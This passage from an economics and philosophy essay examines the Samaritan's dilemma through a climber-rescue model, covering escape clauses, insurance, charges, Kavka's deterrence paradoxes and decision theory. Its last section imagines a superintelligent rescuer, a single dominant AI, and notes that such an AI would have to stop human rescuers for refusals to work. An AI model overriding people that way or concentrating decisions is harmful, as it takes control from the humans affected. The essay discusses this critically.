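The simple rule works better than discretion in a calm economy and worse in a turbulent one. The detailed rule is best in both, but nobody can write it. Haubrich and Ritter remark that the law establishing the American central bank doesn't mention internet money or an oil crisis. Adding exceptions later is also risky. The bank would sometimes do better to ignore even the best detailed rule, but if the rule exempted those moments, people would change their expectations and the average result would be worse.

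Haubrich and Ritter add that a government without a rule can still adopt one later, but a government with a bad rule may be unable to drop it. The case for waiting is stronger when the future is more uncertain. Waiting has a drawback for a rescue team, though, because climbers go on skipping the check.

An *escape clause* is a compromise that permits departures from a simple rule in exceptional circumstances, ideally with a penalty large enough to discourage routine use. In a 1992 model by the political economist Susanne Lohmann, the government incurs a penalty if it overrules a strict central banker, so it intervenes only after large shocks.

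Suppose the valley with the moderately stern manager has to pay a penalty of 40 to overrule him. On a stormy night, sending the team to one injured climber would save only 30, so the manager's refusal stands. If an avalanche buries a village, the valley pays the penalty and sends everyone it has. The penalty works well as long as people cannot create such exceptional circumstances themselves. But if two climbers rope themselves together and are both hurt in the same fall, a rescue in a storm saves 125, and the valley will overrule the manager. A much higher penalty would make refusal credible for pairs too, but it would also discourage the valley from helping in some accidental disasters.

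An escape clause has the same weakness on a flood plain. A government might keep its word and refuse to rescue a single family that built there, but a flooded town looks like the kind of emergency the clause is for. An exception for large disasters therefore gives people a reason to take risks together.

### When somebody else will help

So far, the climber has had only one possible rescuer. Suppose the valley's team sells its helicopter, but a team in the next valley could reach her at a cost of 30. The second team has made no commitment and cares about her as much as the first did. It loses 35 if it goes and 100 if it stays, so it goes. The climber foresees this and skips the check.

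The first team's commitment is fully credible, but it raises the total loss per climb from 2.50 to 3.50, because the careless climber now gets a more expensive rescue. The first team's own loss falls from 2.00 to nothing, while the second team's rises to 3.00. Helpers may therefore want to commit just to pass the burden on. The climber cares whether anyone will come, so a refusal deters her only if every able rescuer also refuses, or if the others are so slow or unreliable that she sees a real chance of being left.

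The Chicago Society took precautions against this. Since it received all the donations sent to the city, potential rivals had less to give. It required recipients of relief not to beg in the street or at people's homes, and gave its subscribers cards for referring beggars to its office. It directed anyone with a claim on another charity to that charity. It also sent people from other cities home, since supporting them would encourage those cities to send their poor to Chicago.

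Even so, it was not the only charity giving aid. In March 1872, a group called the Good Samaritans reported that it had helped 4,975 people, paying special attention to those whose needs other charities had "overlooked or disregarded". The Society was one of its main donors. Such a group can correct another charity's mistakes, which is valuable when visitors make hasty judgments, but people who expect its help have less reason to fear the other charity's refusal.

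A government faces the same difficulty with private charity. In *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*, Currie and Gahvari (2008) explain the economist Stephen Coate's result that even if a government can commit itself not to help poor people who suffer uninsured losses, they may still buy too little insurance because they expect charities to step in. The government cannot easily stop charities from helping, but it can make sure that fewer people need their help.

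### Insurance in place of relief

In *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy*, Coate (1995) considers rich people who care about the poor and a government that gives on their behalf. The poor dislike risk and may suffer a loss. If the government gives them cash, they may not buy insurance and may rely on charity after a loss. Coate argues that the government can avoid the resulting inefficiency by giving them insurance instead.

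For example, a poor man has a 1 in 10 chance of losing 100, and full insurance costs 10. The government gives him 10 in cash so he can buy it. If charity would replace 80 of an uninsured loss, his average loss without insurance is only 2, so he keeps the cash. The rich pay 10 in taxes and an average of 8 to charity, and he still risks losing 20.

If the government gives him insurance rather than cash, the rich save the 8. They could return almost all of it to him in cash and still be better off, and he would be better off too because he would no longer bear any risk. Nobody has to threaten to refuse him help. This remedy also solves the problem of the second helper, because the insurer covers the loss and leaves the charity no need to step in.

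Compulsory saving works in a similar way, though it can leave the recipient worse off. In Lagerlöf's example of the saver and the altruist with incomes of 100, if a law made him save 25, she would not want to give him anything and would keep her whole income. He would have preferred to spend all of his income and receive 20 from her. Someone who favours compulsion for his own good would have to argue that he gives too little weight to his old age.

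In Coate's model, the poor man chooses whether to insure but doesn't choose how careful to be, so insurance still leaves the problem of moral hazard. Whether compulsory insurance makes a climber check her rope depends on how she pays for it.

### Charges and bans

The following table compares five ways of paying for rescue or preventing accidents in the climber's original game, where a rescue costs 20. Collecting money and inspecting ropes cost nothing extra, and the team always goes out.

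| Arrangement | Climber checks? | Climber's loss | Others' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Free rescue** | No | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| **Same insurance premium for everyone (2.00)** | No | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 |
| **Lower premium for those who check (0.20)** | Yes | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| **Those rescued pay the full cost (20)** | Yes | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| **Ban on climbing without a check** | Yes | 1.05 | 0.20 | 1.25 |

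A uniform premium makes climbers pay for the team but gives them no reason to check, since each pays the same either way. Charging less to climbers who do the check gives them a reason, but only if the insurer can see who has done it.

A charge for each rescue requires less information. Careful climbers pay it too if they fall, but they fall only a tenth as often, so everyone has a reason to check. Any charge above about 6 would be enough in this game, even if it didn't cover the full cost of the rescue.

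The charge is also more credible than a refusal, because leaving a climber on the ledge destroys 75 units of welfare, while billing her only transfers money. A team that pities her may still waive the bill, so it would be wise to take a deposit before the climb or let an insurer collect. Charges fail when the person rescued has no money, and they can do harm if fear of the bill makes her call for help too late. A second team that rescues for free would also undercut the first, unless climbers owed the same amount whichever team came.

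A ban doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay. In their flood-plain example, Kydland and Prescott allow for a law against building there. Such a law is easier to enforce than a refusal to rescue because an official can act before anyone is in danger. Stopping a climber at the foot of the wall does her much less harm than refusing to rescue her when she may die without help. But the official has to act early, because once a family has built a house on the flood plain, the government may again prefer building a levee to demolishing the house.

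Bans also work poorly when people differ in how much they gain from taking a risk. In the earlier example of three people whose benefits from recklessness were 2, 6 and 12, a ban on all recklessness would give a total of 0. When a rescue costs 300, that is worse than free rescue, which gave 8. When a rescue costs 800, the ban is better than free rescue, which gave -7, but worse than charging those rescued, which gave 3, because the ban also stops the one person whose risk was worth taking. A ban therefore suits risks that hardly anyone has a good reason to take, so it makes more sense to ban climbing on an unchecked rope than to ban climbing altogether.

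### Help in kind and in advance

The rescue team could also check the rope for the climber. If this took the team the same hour's work, a loss of 1, its total loss per climb would fall from 2.00 under free rescue to 1.20, and the climber's would fall from 0.50 to 0.05. The team would never have to threaten to refuse rescue.

Neil Bruce and Michael Waldman applied a similar idea to poverty in 1991. As Currie and Gahvari explain, people who can claim benefits for as long as they are poor have little reason to invest in skills. They bear the cost, but the government takes back much of the gain by reducing their benefits. One solution is to offer them training now instead of cash.

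Suppose the government tops up every income to 100. A man who will earn 40 next year could raise his earnings to 90 by taking a course that costs 30. His income would be 100 either way, so he has no reason to pay for the course. If the government gave him 30 in cash, he would spend it on something else. If the government paid for the course directly, it would spend 30 now and save 50 in benefits next year.

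Giving early can also prevent overspending. In Bruce and Waldman's earlier model of a family, from 1990, a parent who gives everything in the first period leaves the child no reason to squander money in the hope of a larger gift later. But without the prospect of a later gift, a selfish child also has no reason to protect the family's income, so the parent has to decide which problem is worse.

Help in kind has to be hard to resell, or it amounts to cash. It also has to be effective. Currie and Gahvari report that most evaluations of job training find only modest gains in work or earnings, perhaps because the courses are too short and superficial. Schooling has a better record. Some governments now give poor parents cash on condition that their children attend school or visit a clinic. VoxEU, a site where economists summarize research, describes these payments as a possible response to the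 Samaritan's dilemma.

Governments give help in kind for many other reasons, so its wide use is weak evidence that they are trying to solve the dilemma. Currie and Gahvari think paternalism and donors' concern about what the poor consume explain more of its use than the dilemma does. In the United States, much of this help goes to elderly people, who are not expected to train for a new job.

Helpers also cannot take every precaution for the people they help. A rescue team can inspect a climber's rope, but only the climber can decide to turn back when the weather changes. Similarly, a government can pay for a course but cannot make anyone study.

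## Whether a good and rational agent can intend not to rescue

A helper who cannot bind herself, delegate the decision or charge for her help can still try to resolve to refuse. If people could tell that she meant it, they would take more care. Most philosophical work on whether a good and rational person could form such an intention is about nuclear weapons. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, described a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Retaliating would be wrong because it would kill many millions of innocent people.

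### Kavka's paradoxes

Kavka called this a *special deterrent situation* and defined it by four conditions:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people. (A bluff would probably fail.)
2. The intention would very likely prevent the offence.
3. Both harms are very large, and the threatened harm is about as large as the offence or smaller.
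4. If the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka argued that in such a situation it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts a principle that philosophers seldom state, that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. For example, if a man's murder plan fails only because his victim dies of a heart attack first, we think him as bad as a murderer. The principle seems obvious because an intention usually matters only through the act it leads to. But a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it works, the intended act never happens.

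Kavka also argued that a good and rational defender cannot form the intention. A defender who doesn't treat conclusive moral reasons as conclusive isn't good, and one who does but is disposed to act against them anyway isn't rational. Kavka described the good defender as "a captive in the prison of his own virtue", unable to form an intention that a vengeful person could form easily.

He can escape only by becoming a worse person. He could start a process that he expects to change his values, as a lazy student might enrol at a fine college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. Morality may therefore require someone to corrupt himself, and may also forbid someone who is already vengeful to reform. Kavka found these conclusions hard to accept but saw no entirely satisfactory way to avoid them.

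### A threat to withhold rescue

The climber's game meets some of Kavka's conditions. A bluff would not fool climbers who know the rescue team, but a sincere intention to refuse careless climbers would work, since even a small chance of being left on the ledge makes the check worthwhile. After a fall, the team has strong reasons to rescue the climber.

But the harms differ greatly in size. Skipping the check raises the average combined loss by 1.25, while leaving a climber on the ledge adds 75. Kavka's argument for forming the intention assumed that people should do the most useful thing when a very great deal is at stake and serious injustice would otherwise follow. The stakes of one skipped check are far too small for that premise, so the team would need a broader one, such as that it should always do whatever is most useful. Kavka's premise might cover a helper on whom whole populations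 relied, if those populations' carelessness added up to a catastrophe.

The argument that a good agent cannot form the intention doesn't depend on how much is at stake. For the rescue team, it runs as follows:

1. If a careless climber falls, the team will have conclusive moral reasons to go out.
2. The team knows this in advance.
3. A good team treats conclusive moral reasons as conclusive.
4. A rational team does not intend to act against reasons that it treats as conclusive.
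5. A good and rational team therefore cannot intend to stay in the hut, even if the intention would make every climber check her rope.

The team could try to corrupt itself, but caring less would not be enough. A team that cared too little to rescue careless climbers would also leave careful ones on the ledge, since their injuries are just as bad. To refuse only the careless, the team would need a more specific fault, such as contempt for people who bring trouble on themselves. Buchanan regarded strategic courage as a strength, but if the helper has conclusive reasons to rescue, acquiring that courage means acquiring a fault.

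Kavka compared three people who might face such a choice. One refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, one succeeds in corrupting himself, and one sincerely tries and fails. Kavka thought we are inclined to admire the third most. In the valley, he would be a rescuer who spent the spring trying to harden himself against careless climbers but still went out for the first one who fell. Climbers who knew him well would have expected him to come and skipped their checks.

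The team's intention is easier to justify than that of Kavka's defender, because the team threatens only to withhold help, whereas the defender threatens to do harm. Many people who think it is always wrong to kill an innocent person do not think it is always wrong to let one die, and few would demand that a rescuer fly into a storm that will probably kill him. If a rescue is that dangerous, the team may refuse it without doing wrong, so it can also intend to refuse. The paradox returns when the rescue is safe enough that the team ought to go.

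An omission is harder to keep up than an attack, though, because a team that stays in its hut can change its mind for as long as the climber is alive, whereas a launched missile can't be recalled. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences gives the distinction between harm and omission no weight of its own, since the climber loses 95 units more if the team stays, whatever one calls its decision.

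### Wanting to intend

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, gave an example in which a good reason to have an intention is not enough to produce it. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by the morning, and you will be free not to drink.

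You would gladly drink the toxin and be ill for a day if you had to do so to get a million dollars. But by the afternoon, drinking can't affect whether you get the money, so you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If you plan tonight to change your mind tomorrow, you do not intend to drink. The contract forbids you to hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

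Kavka concluded that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act itself, rather than commands people can give themselves. People can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them, and the same is true of beliefs. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide, though not universal, agreement that ordinary rational people could not form that intention just by making a decision.

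The rescue team is in the same position each spring. If the team intended to refuse careless climbers, climbers would check their ropes, which is an excellent reason to have the intention. But this benefit is not a reason to leave a careless climber on the ledge in July, and repeating "we will not go" in the hut would not change that.

The team's case differs from the puzzle in two ways. First, the team won't have to refuse anybody if its intention works, whereas the person in the puzzle expects to face the toxin. That might make it easier for the team to believe in its own resolve, because it can avoid thinking about the climber on the ledge. Second, the team's refusal makes somebody else suffer, whereas the person who drinks the toxin suffers for her own gain. She may be entitled to accept a day of her own illness as part of a bargain, but the team may not be entitled to accept the climber's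 death that way.

### Acting on a rational intention

According to the summary in *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991), the philosopher David Gauthier held in 1984 that if having an intention best serves an agent's aims, it is rational to have it and to carry it out, even if the act itself does not serve those aims. On this view, the team could intend to refuse because it would be rational to refuse.

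Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, replied that forming an intention and carrying it out are separate acts, so it may be right, without contradiction, to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Sadly, Lewis wrote, the right act might cause the wrong one. A rescue team could therefore be right to adopt a policy of refusal in May and wrong to follow it in July.

Gauthier later gave up part of his view. In *Assure and Threaten*, he (1994) proposed that someone about to carry out an intention should ask whether doing so leaves her better off than if she had never formed it. A person who drinks the toxin gets a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than neither, so she should drink. Gauthier thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

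Threats usually fail this test. In Gauthier's example, two farmers share a lane. One proposes to stop helping with repairs, and the other threatens to let the lane fall into ruin. If the first farmer stops anyway, the second would rather repair the lane alone than lose it. He knows that carrying out the threat would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so he cannot make it sincerely. The case closely resembles rescue because the farmer threatens not to do something useful. A team that threatens to refuse rescue and then leaves a careless climber on the ledge also does worse than if it had made no threat, because without the threat it would have gone out to rescue the climber.

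Gauthier allowed an exception for threats that belong to a beneficial policy. A firm may retaliate against every competitor who cuts prices, even when a particular retaliation loses money, if the policy as a whole leaves it better off. The same reasoning could justify a refusal in the valley. Suppose 1 climber in 100 skips the check whatever the team does. In 1,000 climbs, 10 people skip the check and one of them falls. Refusing to rescue her adds 75 to the combined loss, but the checks that the other 990 climbers make because of the policy reduce that loss by 1,237.5, so the policy is beneficial overall.

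Gauthier argued, however, that a rational agent cannot sincerely make an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would harm the agent more, if carried out, than the policy could benefit it. By the same reasoning, a government might sincerely intend to leave one flooded house unprotected, but not a whole city. People would then have a reason to take risks together, as they would with an escape clause.

The benefits of a policy of not rescuing are also a doubtful reason to refuse the climber who is on the ledge now. Rescuing her can't undo the checks that climbers have already made, and future checks depend on what later climbers learn. If they will hear of the rescue, the team has an ordinary concern for its reputation, but if nobody will ever hear of it, refusing lets her die and protects no one. Gauthier could answer that a team willing to make secret exceptions could never have sincerely adopted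 a policy without them. That explains why the team would have had difficulty forming the intention, but it doesn't answer Lewis's objection to carrying it out.

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, finds problems with both of Gauthier's theories. He judges them by Gauthier's own standard, that the right theory of rationality is the one that best serves an agent's aims when the agent follows it. Even a theory that met this standard might not settle what the team should do. Gauthier stressed that his 1994 article was about rationality and left morality aside.

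### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), distinguished two ways of choosing plans. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want later and adopts only plans she will then want to follow. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and follows it because she adopted it, even if she would otherwise prefer something else.

A sophisticated rescue team knows it will attempt a rescue whenever it can, so it must either accept that some climbers will be careless or sell its helicopter and abandon the careful ones too. A resolute team keeps the helicopter, rescues careful climbers and refuses careless ones. If climbers know the team is resolute, they all check their ropes. McClennen's approach has the advantage that resolve requires no sacrifice, whereas physical commitments often destroy something useful.

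Resolve is easiest to defend when the person who has to follow the plan has already gained from it. Someone deciding whether to drink the toxin already has the million dollars, and a farmer who promised to return a neighbour's help already has his field harvested. The rescue team has gained from other climbers' checks, but in this case the plan's only result is an injured woman who never agreed to it. Sticking to a plan at one's own expense may be integrity, but a rescuer needs a better justification than that for letting someone else die.

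### Newcomb's problem and expectations

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous, a player can take two boxes or only the second. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both gives her $1,000 more than taking only the second. But players who take only the second usually leave much richer.

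Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, found a practical example of Newcomb's problem in *rational expectations*, the theory that people forecast policy by reasoning correctly about what the government will do. Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter (1982), in *Rational expectations of government policy*, had already made the connection. The central bank is the player and the public is the predictor. In the table below, "restraint" means taking one box, keeping inflation low or refusing to rescue, depending on the case.

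| What others expect | What the agent does | Player gets | Central bank gets | Rescue team's combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | Gives in | $1,001,000 | Surprise inflation, lower unemployment | 1.25 |
| **Restraint** | Shows restraint | $1,000,000 | Low inflation, normal unemployment | 2.00 |
| **Giving in** | Gives in | $1,000 | High inflation, normal unemployment | 2.50 |
| **Giving in** | Shows restraint | Nothing | Low inflation, higher unemployment | 10.00 |

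The order of preference is the same in all three columns. Once others have formed their expectations, giving in is always better, but agents expected to show restraint do better than those expected to give in. Kydland and Prescott's planner with discretion behaves like a player who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The comparison makes Newcomb's problem less exotic, because the predictor can be an ordinary person who knows what the agent wants. It also connects the philosophers' question to the economists'. The economist Halperin concludes in *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* that the correct answer depends on when one asks. Before the prediction, a player who can commit should commit to taking one box, but once the boxes are in front of her, she should take both.

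### Choosing a policy

Supporters of *functional decision theory*, which the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, think that the same answer can be right at both moments. They treat a decision as the output of a procedure. A good predictor works out what that procedure will produce, so the prediction and the decision both depend on it. The agent should therefore choose the output that would have the best results everywhere the procedure matters, including in the predictor's reasoning, so she takes one box. In the closely related *updateless decision theory*, an agent follows the policy that looked best before she knew which situation she would be in, even after she finds out.

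A team that reasoned in this way would compare policies. If climbers predict the team's behavior accurately, the average loss is 2.50 if it rescues everyone and 1.25 if it refuses careless climbers, so it refuses them. It needs no corruption or helicopter sale to do this. If every climber predicts the team perfectly, it never has to leave anyone, because a climber who foresees refusal checks her rope.

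Real climbers are less perceptive. Some will skip the check even if the team would refuse them, and each of them adds an average loss of 10. If more than 1 climber in 7 is like this, refusal does worse than rescuing everyone. Functional decision theory favours refusal only if climbers' expectations depend on how the team decides. If they rely on an old guidebook that promises rescue, the team's present reasoning doesn't influence them, and the theory also recommends going out.

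If a careless climber is on the ledge, the threat not to rescue her has already failed to deter her. A supporter of updateless decision theory replies that the team should judge its policy across all the climbs that could have happened, of which this is an unlucky one. That is a good argument, before the season starts, for wanting to be a team that judges this way. It is less convincing beside the ledge, where the team knows which climb has happened and can't help anyone in the others.

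Halperin objects that the newer theories assume commitment without stating it. If choosing means writing a program that nobody can alter afterwards, the program will keep to the policy. But if the agent can rewrite the program after others have read it, the temptation to abandon the policy returns. A commenter on Halperin's essay replies that AI designers do decide in advance, so they need to know which procedure will later take one box. Both points seem right. The theory describes a kind of agent that one might want to build, but it doesn't establish that a particular agent is of that kind or could prove it to others.

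A second difficulty arises if climbers reason in the same way. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* describes a regress in which each agent wants to base its decision on a prediction of how the other's decision depends on its own. In a symmetrical game, each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion, but rescue is not symmetrical. The team could adopt a policy of refusing to rescue careless climbers, and a climber could adopt a policy of being careless whatever the team threatens. Gauthier similarly noted that resisting threats may be a rational policy. In the passive version of Buchanan's game, whoever committed first got the outcome they liked best, and choosing policies does not by itself determine who commits first.

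### The climber on the ledge and the climbers nobody sees

Even if the team could form the intention not to rescue, whether it should carry it out is a moral question. The main argument against doing so is the *duty of easy rescue*, which requires anyone who can save a life with little sacrifice to do so. In Peter Singer's well-known 1972 example, a passer-by can save a child drowning in a shallow pond but will muddy his clothes. Few people would excuse him if he walked on so that other parents would watch their children more closely.

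His reason for not rescuing the child would make the omission worse. When a doctor has too little medicine and treats one patient instead of another, the second patient's death helps nobody, and the doctor would be glad if she recovered by herself. But someone who lets the child drown as a lesson is using the child's death, because the lesson would be lost if the child climbed out unaided.

But a firm policy would protect other people before they got into trouble. A *rule consequentialist* judges acts by rules, and rules by what would happen if people generally accepted them. To adapt the climber's game to deaths, suppose that 5 in 100 climbers who fall die even if a team goes out, and that all who fall die if no team does. If rescue is free, everyone skips the check. Otherwise everyone checks except a few whom no policy influences. The table gives the deaths in 10,000 climbs.

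| Policy | 1 in 100 skip regardless | 1 in 20 skip regardless |
|---|---|---|
| **Rescue everyone free of charge** | 50 | 50 |
| **Refuse careless climbers** | 15 | 55 |
| **Refuse everyone** | 109 | 145 |
| **Rescue everyone and charge them** | 5 | 7 |

If 1 climber in 100 is beyond influence, a policy of refusing to rescue the careless leaves 10 people to die whom the team could have tried to save, but it reduces total deaths from 50 to 15. No one can identify the 35 people who survive because the policy led them to check their ropes. A rule consequentialist can fairly say that their lives matter as much as those of the people calling for help, and that a team that responds only to the calls neglects those 35.

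If more than about 4.5 per cent of climbers skip the check regardless, refusing to rescue careless climbers loses more lives than it saves. The 35 people saved would also have chosen to skip the check if rescue had been free. Protecting them from a risk they were willing to take is a weaker reason to let somebody die than protecting people who had no choice, such as rescuers who might be killed on the mountain.

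The people left on the ledge are also not the ones the threat was meant to deter. A climber who would be careless if she expected rescue will check her rope once she believes the team won't come. Those who still fall without a proper check include people who never heard of the policy, people who thought they had tied the knot correctly, and children whose parents did not check for them. The better the threat works, the larger their share of these falls. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, discusses cases in which a harm that would otherwise be wrong may become permissible once a threat has failed to deter a wrongdoer. One could similarly argue that a climber who ignores a clear warning loses part of her claim to rescue, but that argument does not apply to a child or to someone who made an honest mistake, because neither ignored a warning.

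The team could make exceptions for children and for people who made honest mistakes. A child's age is easy to establish, although parents might then take less care to keep their children safe. Honest mistakes are harder to verify, because every careless climber would claim to have made one, and the team can't inspect the knots before it decides. If it gives people the benefit of the doubt, it will rescue nearly everyone.

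Rule consequentialists also have to decide what their rules permit in a disaster. Kavka raised this problem for rule utilitarians, who judge rules by the welfare they produce. If their rules require the most useful act whenever an enormous amount is at stake, the paradoxes of deterrence return. If the rules don't require it, they give too little weight to momentous acts. In the valley, a rule with an exception for disasters would save twenty schoolchildren stranded on the wall, but it would have the same weakness as an escape clause. A rule without the exception would leave the children there.

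*Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) analyses games in which everybody does best on average if all follow a rule, but each player does better by breaking it, whatever the others do. Rescue teams are in this position if climbers judge them as a group, since each team can save the person on its own ledge and rely on the others to be strict. Teaching rescuers to resist this temptation and ignore careless climbers' calls may also make them slower to answer careful climbers.

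Rule consequentialists must also compare refusal with every other rule that people could adopt. In the table, rescuing everyone and charging them leads to 5 deaths, while refusing the careless leads to 15, because the charge makes climbers check their ropes and the team still goes out for those who don't. Charging also leads to fewer deaths than refusal when more climbers would be careless under either rule. If the team could charge a dying climber for her rescue, it would have a hard time justifying to her why it refused to rescue her in order to deter others.

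## Whether cheap and skilful rescue removes the problem

In the earlier examples, refusing to rescue looked attractive only when rescue placed a heavy burden on someone. A benevolent superintelligence might bring the climber down with almost no effort. It might also know whether she had checked her rope, foresee the accident, and be the only one powerful enough to help.

### When rescue costs nothing

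In the example with three people, recklessness gives them benefits of 2, 6 and 12. Each reckless person has a 1 per cent chance of an accident, which does her 1,000 units of harm without rescue and 100 with it. The table shows what happens as the cost of rescue falls.

| Cost of rescue | With rescue, she is reckless if her benefit is above | With rescue, her risk is worth taking if her benefit is above | Total if the helper rescues everyone | Total if it rescues nobody |
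|---|---|---|---|---|
| **800** | 1 | 9 | -7 | 2 |
| **300** | 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| **30** | 1 | 1.3 | 16.1 | 2 |
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 17 | 2 |

When rescue costs nothing, the two thresholds meet at 1. Rescuing a person then imposes no loss on anyone else, so if she thinks only of herself, she takes exactly the risks that are worth taking. With rescue, the three benefits total 20 and the average losses total 3, leaving 17, while the total without rescue is still 2. On this count, there is no longer a case for refusal. The bracketed term in Kydland and Prescott's condition is then zero.

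The cost doesn't have to fall to zero. In this example, refusing everyone was worthwhile only at a cost above 500, and even refusing a few people at random did more harm than good below about 250. The waste from free rescue also shrinks faster than the cost. With many people whose benefits are spread evenly, if the cost falls to a tenth, only a tenth as many people take wasteful risks and each wastes a tenth as much on average, so the total waste falls to a hundredth.

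The climber's game gives a similar result. If a rescue imposed a loss of less than about 6 on the team, instead of 20, the check would no longer reduce the total loss. If rescue imposed no loss on the team, the total would be 0.50 when she skips the check and 1.05 when she does it. She has ten times as many accidents when she skips it, which would look alarming in the accident statistics, but she is better off and nobody else is worse off.

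Skilful rescue helps less if it is still expensive. Suppose the helper becomes so skilful that a rescued person suffers no harm, but each rescue still costs others 300. The total for the three people rises from 8 to 11. But a fourth person, who gains only 0.5 from recklessness, would have taken care when an accident still hurt. Now she is reckless too, and others lose 3 on average so that she can gain 0.5. Better rescue makes people less careful, which is harmless only if their carelessness no longer burdens anyone.

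*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a very favourable future in which a well-aligned AI runs a fully automated economy. Even there, output that people consume is not available for investment, so a superintelligence's rescues would use resources that had other uses. But that economy also grows very fast, and rescuing a climber would take a tiny share of its output. It is therefore plausible that rescue from ordinary accidents would be nearly free. This is less plausible for a war, or for a city that people have built below sea level because they expect the AI to hold back the water.

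### Better knowledge and fewer helpers

A rescue team can't inspect a climber's knots before it decides whether to go. A superintelligence might know whether she checked them, so it could refuse rescue only to climbers who hadn't. It could instead use that knowledge to charge careful climbers a lower premium. In the climber's game, both policies give a total loss of 1.25, but the lower premium does so without relying on a threat to leave anyone on the ledge. If rescue is free, the AI has no reason to adopt either policy.

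The AI would also have to watch people closely to know who is careful. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), the philosopher Bostrom compares a society with much less privacy to a village where everyone knows how everyone else behaves. His instinct is to side with people who resist surveillance, but on reflection he is agnostic about whether surveillance would make the future better. A helper that charges for each rescue doesn't need to watch anyone, so it can avoid the question.

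Growiec and Prettner expect a single AI to end up making the important decisions. Software can be copied perfectly and run on all available hardware, and they think small differences between rival AIs would grow as each improved itself. A single dominant helper would find it easier to refuse because no equally capable rival could provide the rescue instead, and because it would benefit every time a refusal led someone to take more care later, unlike one brave helper among many.

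However, people would still rescue one another. If the AI refused to fetch a careless climber and the valley's old team went instead, the total loss per climb would be 2.50, five times as much as if the AI had gone for free. To make its refusal effective, the AI would have to stop human rescuers too, which is harsher than anything Buchanan proposed.

Growiec and Prettner give their well-aligned AI the same objective as a benevolent human planner. That doesn't settle whether it would face the dilemma, because Kydland and Prescott's planner had the right objective too. In Growiec and Prettner's baseline calculation, the AI chooses how much people consume over time, and nobody decides how careful to be.

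### Losses that rescue leaves behind

The result at zero cost holds only if a person's recklessness causes no loss to anyone else. Some losses would remain even if rescue were free. Losses that the reckless person already weighs against her benefit create no dilemma. If she ignores a loss, refusing to rescue her must still work better than the other remedies to be justified.

Even a superintelligence may reach some people too late or be unable to undo every injury. The climber has a strong reason to consider this, because her own life is at risk. In the example with three people, she takes care when her benefit is below 1 because a rescue would still leave 100 units of harm.

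Even when rescue is free, more people can die than if everyone were careful and still got rescued. In the earlier example, where 5 in 100 falls were fatal despite rescue, 10,000 climbs led to 50 deaths when everyone skipped the rope check and would have led to 5 if everyone had done it. A more skilful rescuer who lost only 1 in 1,000 of those who fell would reduce the 50 deaths to 1. If the rescuer refused everyone, at least 100 would die, even if every climber checked her rope.

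A death also hurts the climber's family, and she may give their grief too little weight. Suppose that in the example with three people, relatives suffer half as much harm as the victim. The total is then 15.5 with free rescue and -3 with refusal. Relatives suffer most under refusal, so it is a poor way to protect them from grief.

Harm to strangers is a more serious problem. A falling climber may knock rocks onto people below, and she may not care whether they get hurt. In the next table, rescue is free, but every accident also does a bystander harm that the AI can't undo. Under the last policy, anyone who has an accident pays for that harm.

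| Policy | Harm to bystander of 300 | Harm to bystander of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rescue everyone** | 8 | -7 |
| **Rescue nobody** | -1 | -6 |
| **Rescue everyone and charge for the harm** | 10 | 3 |

Refusal is a worse remedy for harm to bystanders than for the burden on rescuers. A team that stays in its hut avoids the burden, but leaving a climber on the ledge doesn't help the bystander hit by the rocks. Refusing everyone is better than rescuing everyone only if the harm to the bystander is above 750, compared with 500 when the same loss fell on rescuers. Once an accident has happened, the AI would always prefer to rescue the climber, because the bystander's injury is the same either way. Charging for the harm does better than refusal at both levels.

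### Lost skill and effort

People may also stop learning to look after themselves. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky observes that some parents help their children so much that the children don't become strong. A child with a hundred-million-dollar trust fund still has things to do, but may not want any of them enough to make an effort. People in the experiments on AI assistance also gave up sooner after receiving help.

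A climber who forgets how to tie a knot because she will never need to may not miss the skill, but other people can depend on it. Her partner relies on her to hold the rope, and her children learn from her. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines a highly capable AI that offers to relieve people of the fatigue of making decisions in exchange for their autonomy. It predicts that many would accept, and argues that citizens without autonomy could not vote freely. A person who stops thinking about politics loses only one vote's worth of influence, but everyone has to live under the resulting government.

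Suppose also that the AI is unavailable one day in a thousand. A climber who considers only herself will barely notice, because the average harm from an accident rises from 100 to 100.9. But if nobody has called the valley's team for twenty years, it will have disbanded, and everyone who is in trouble when the AI is unavailable will be stranded. Each person who relied on the AI contributed a little to the team's disbanding without taking that into account.

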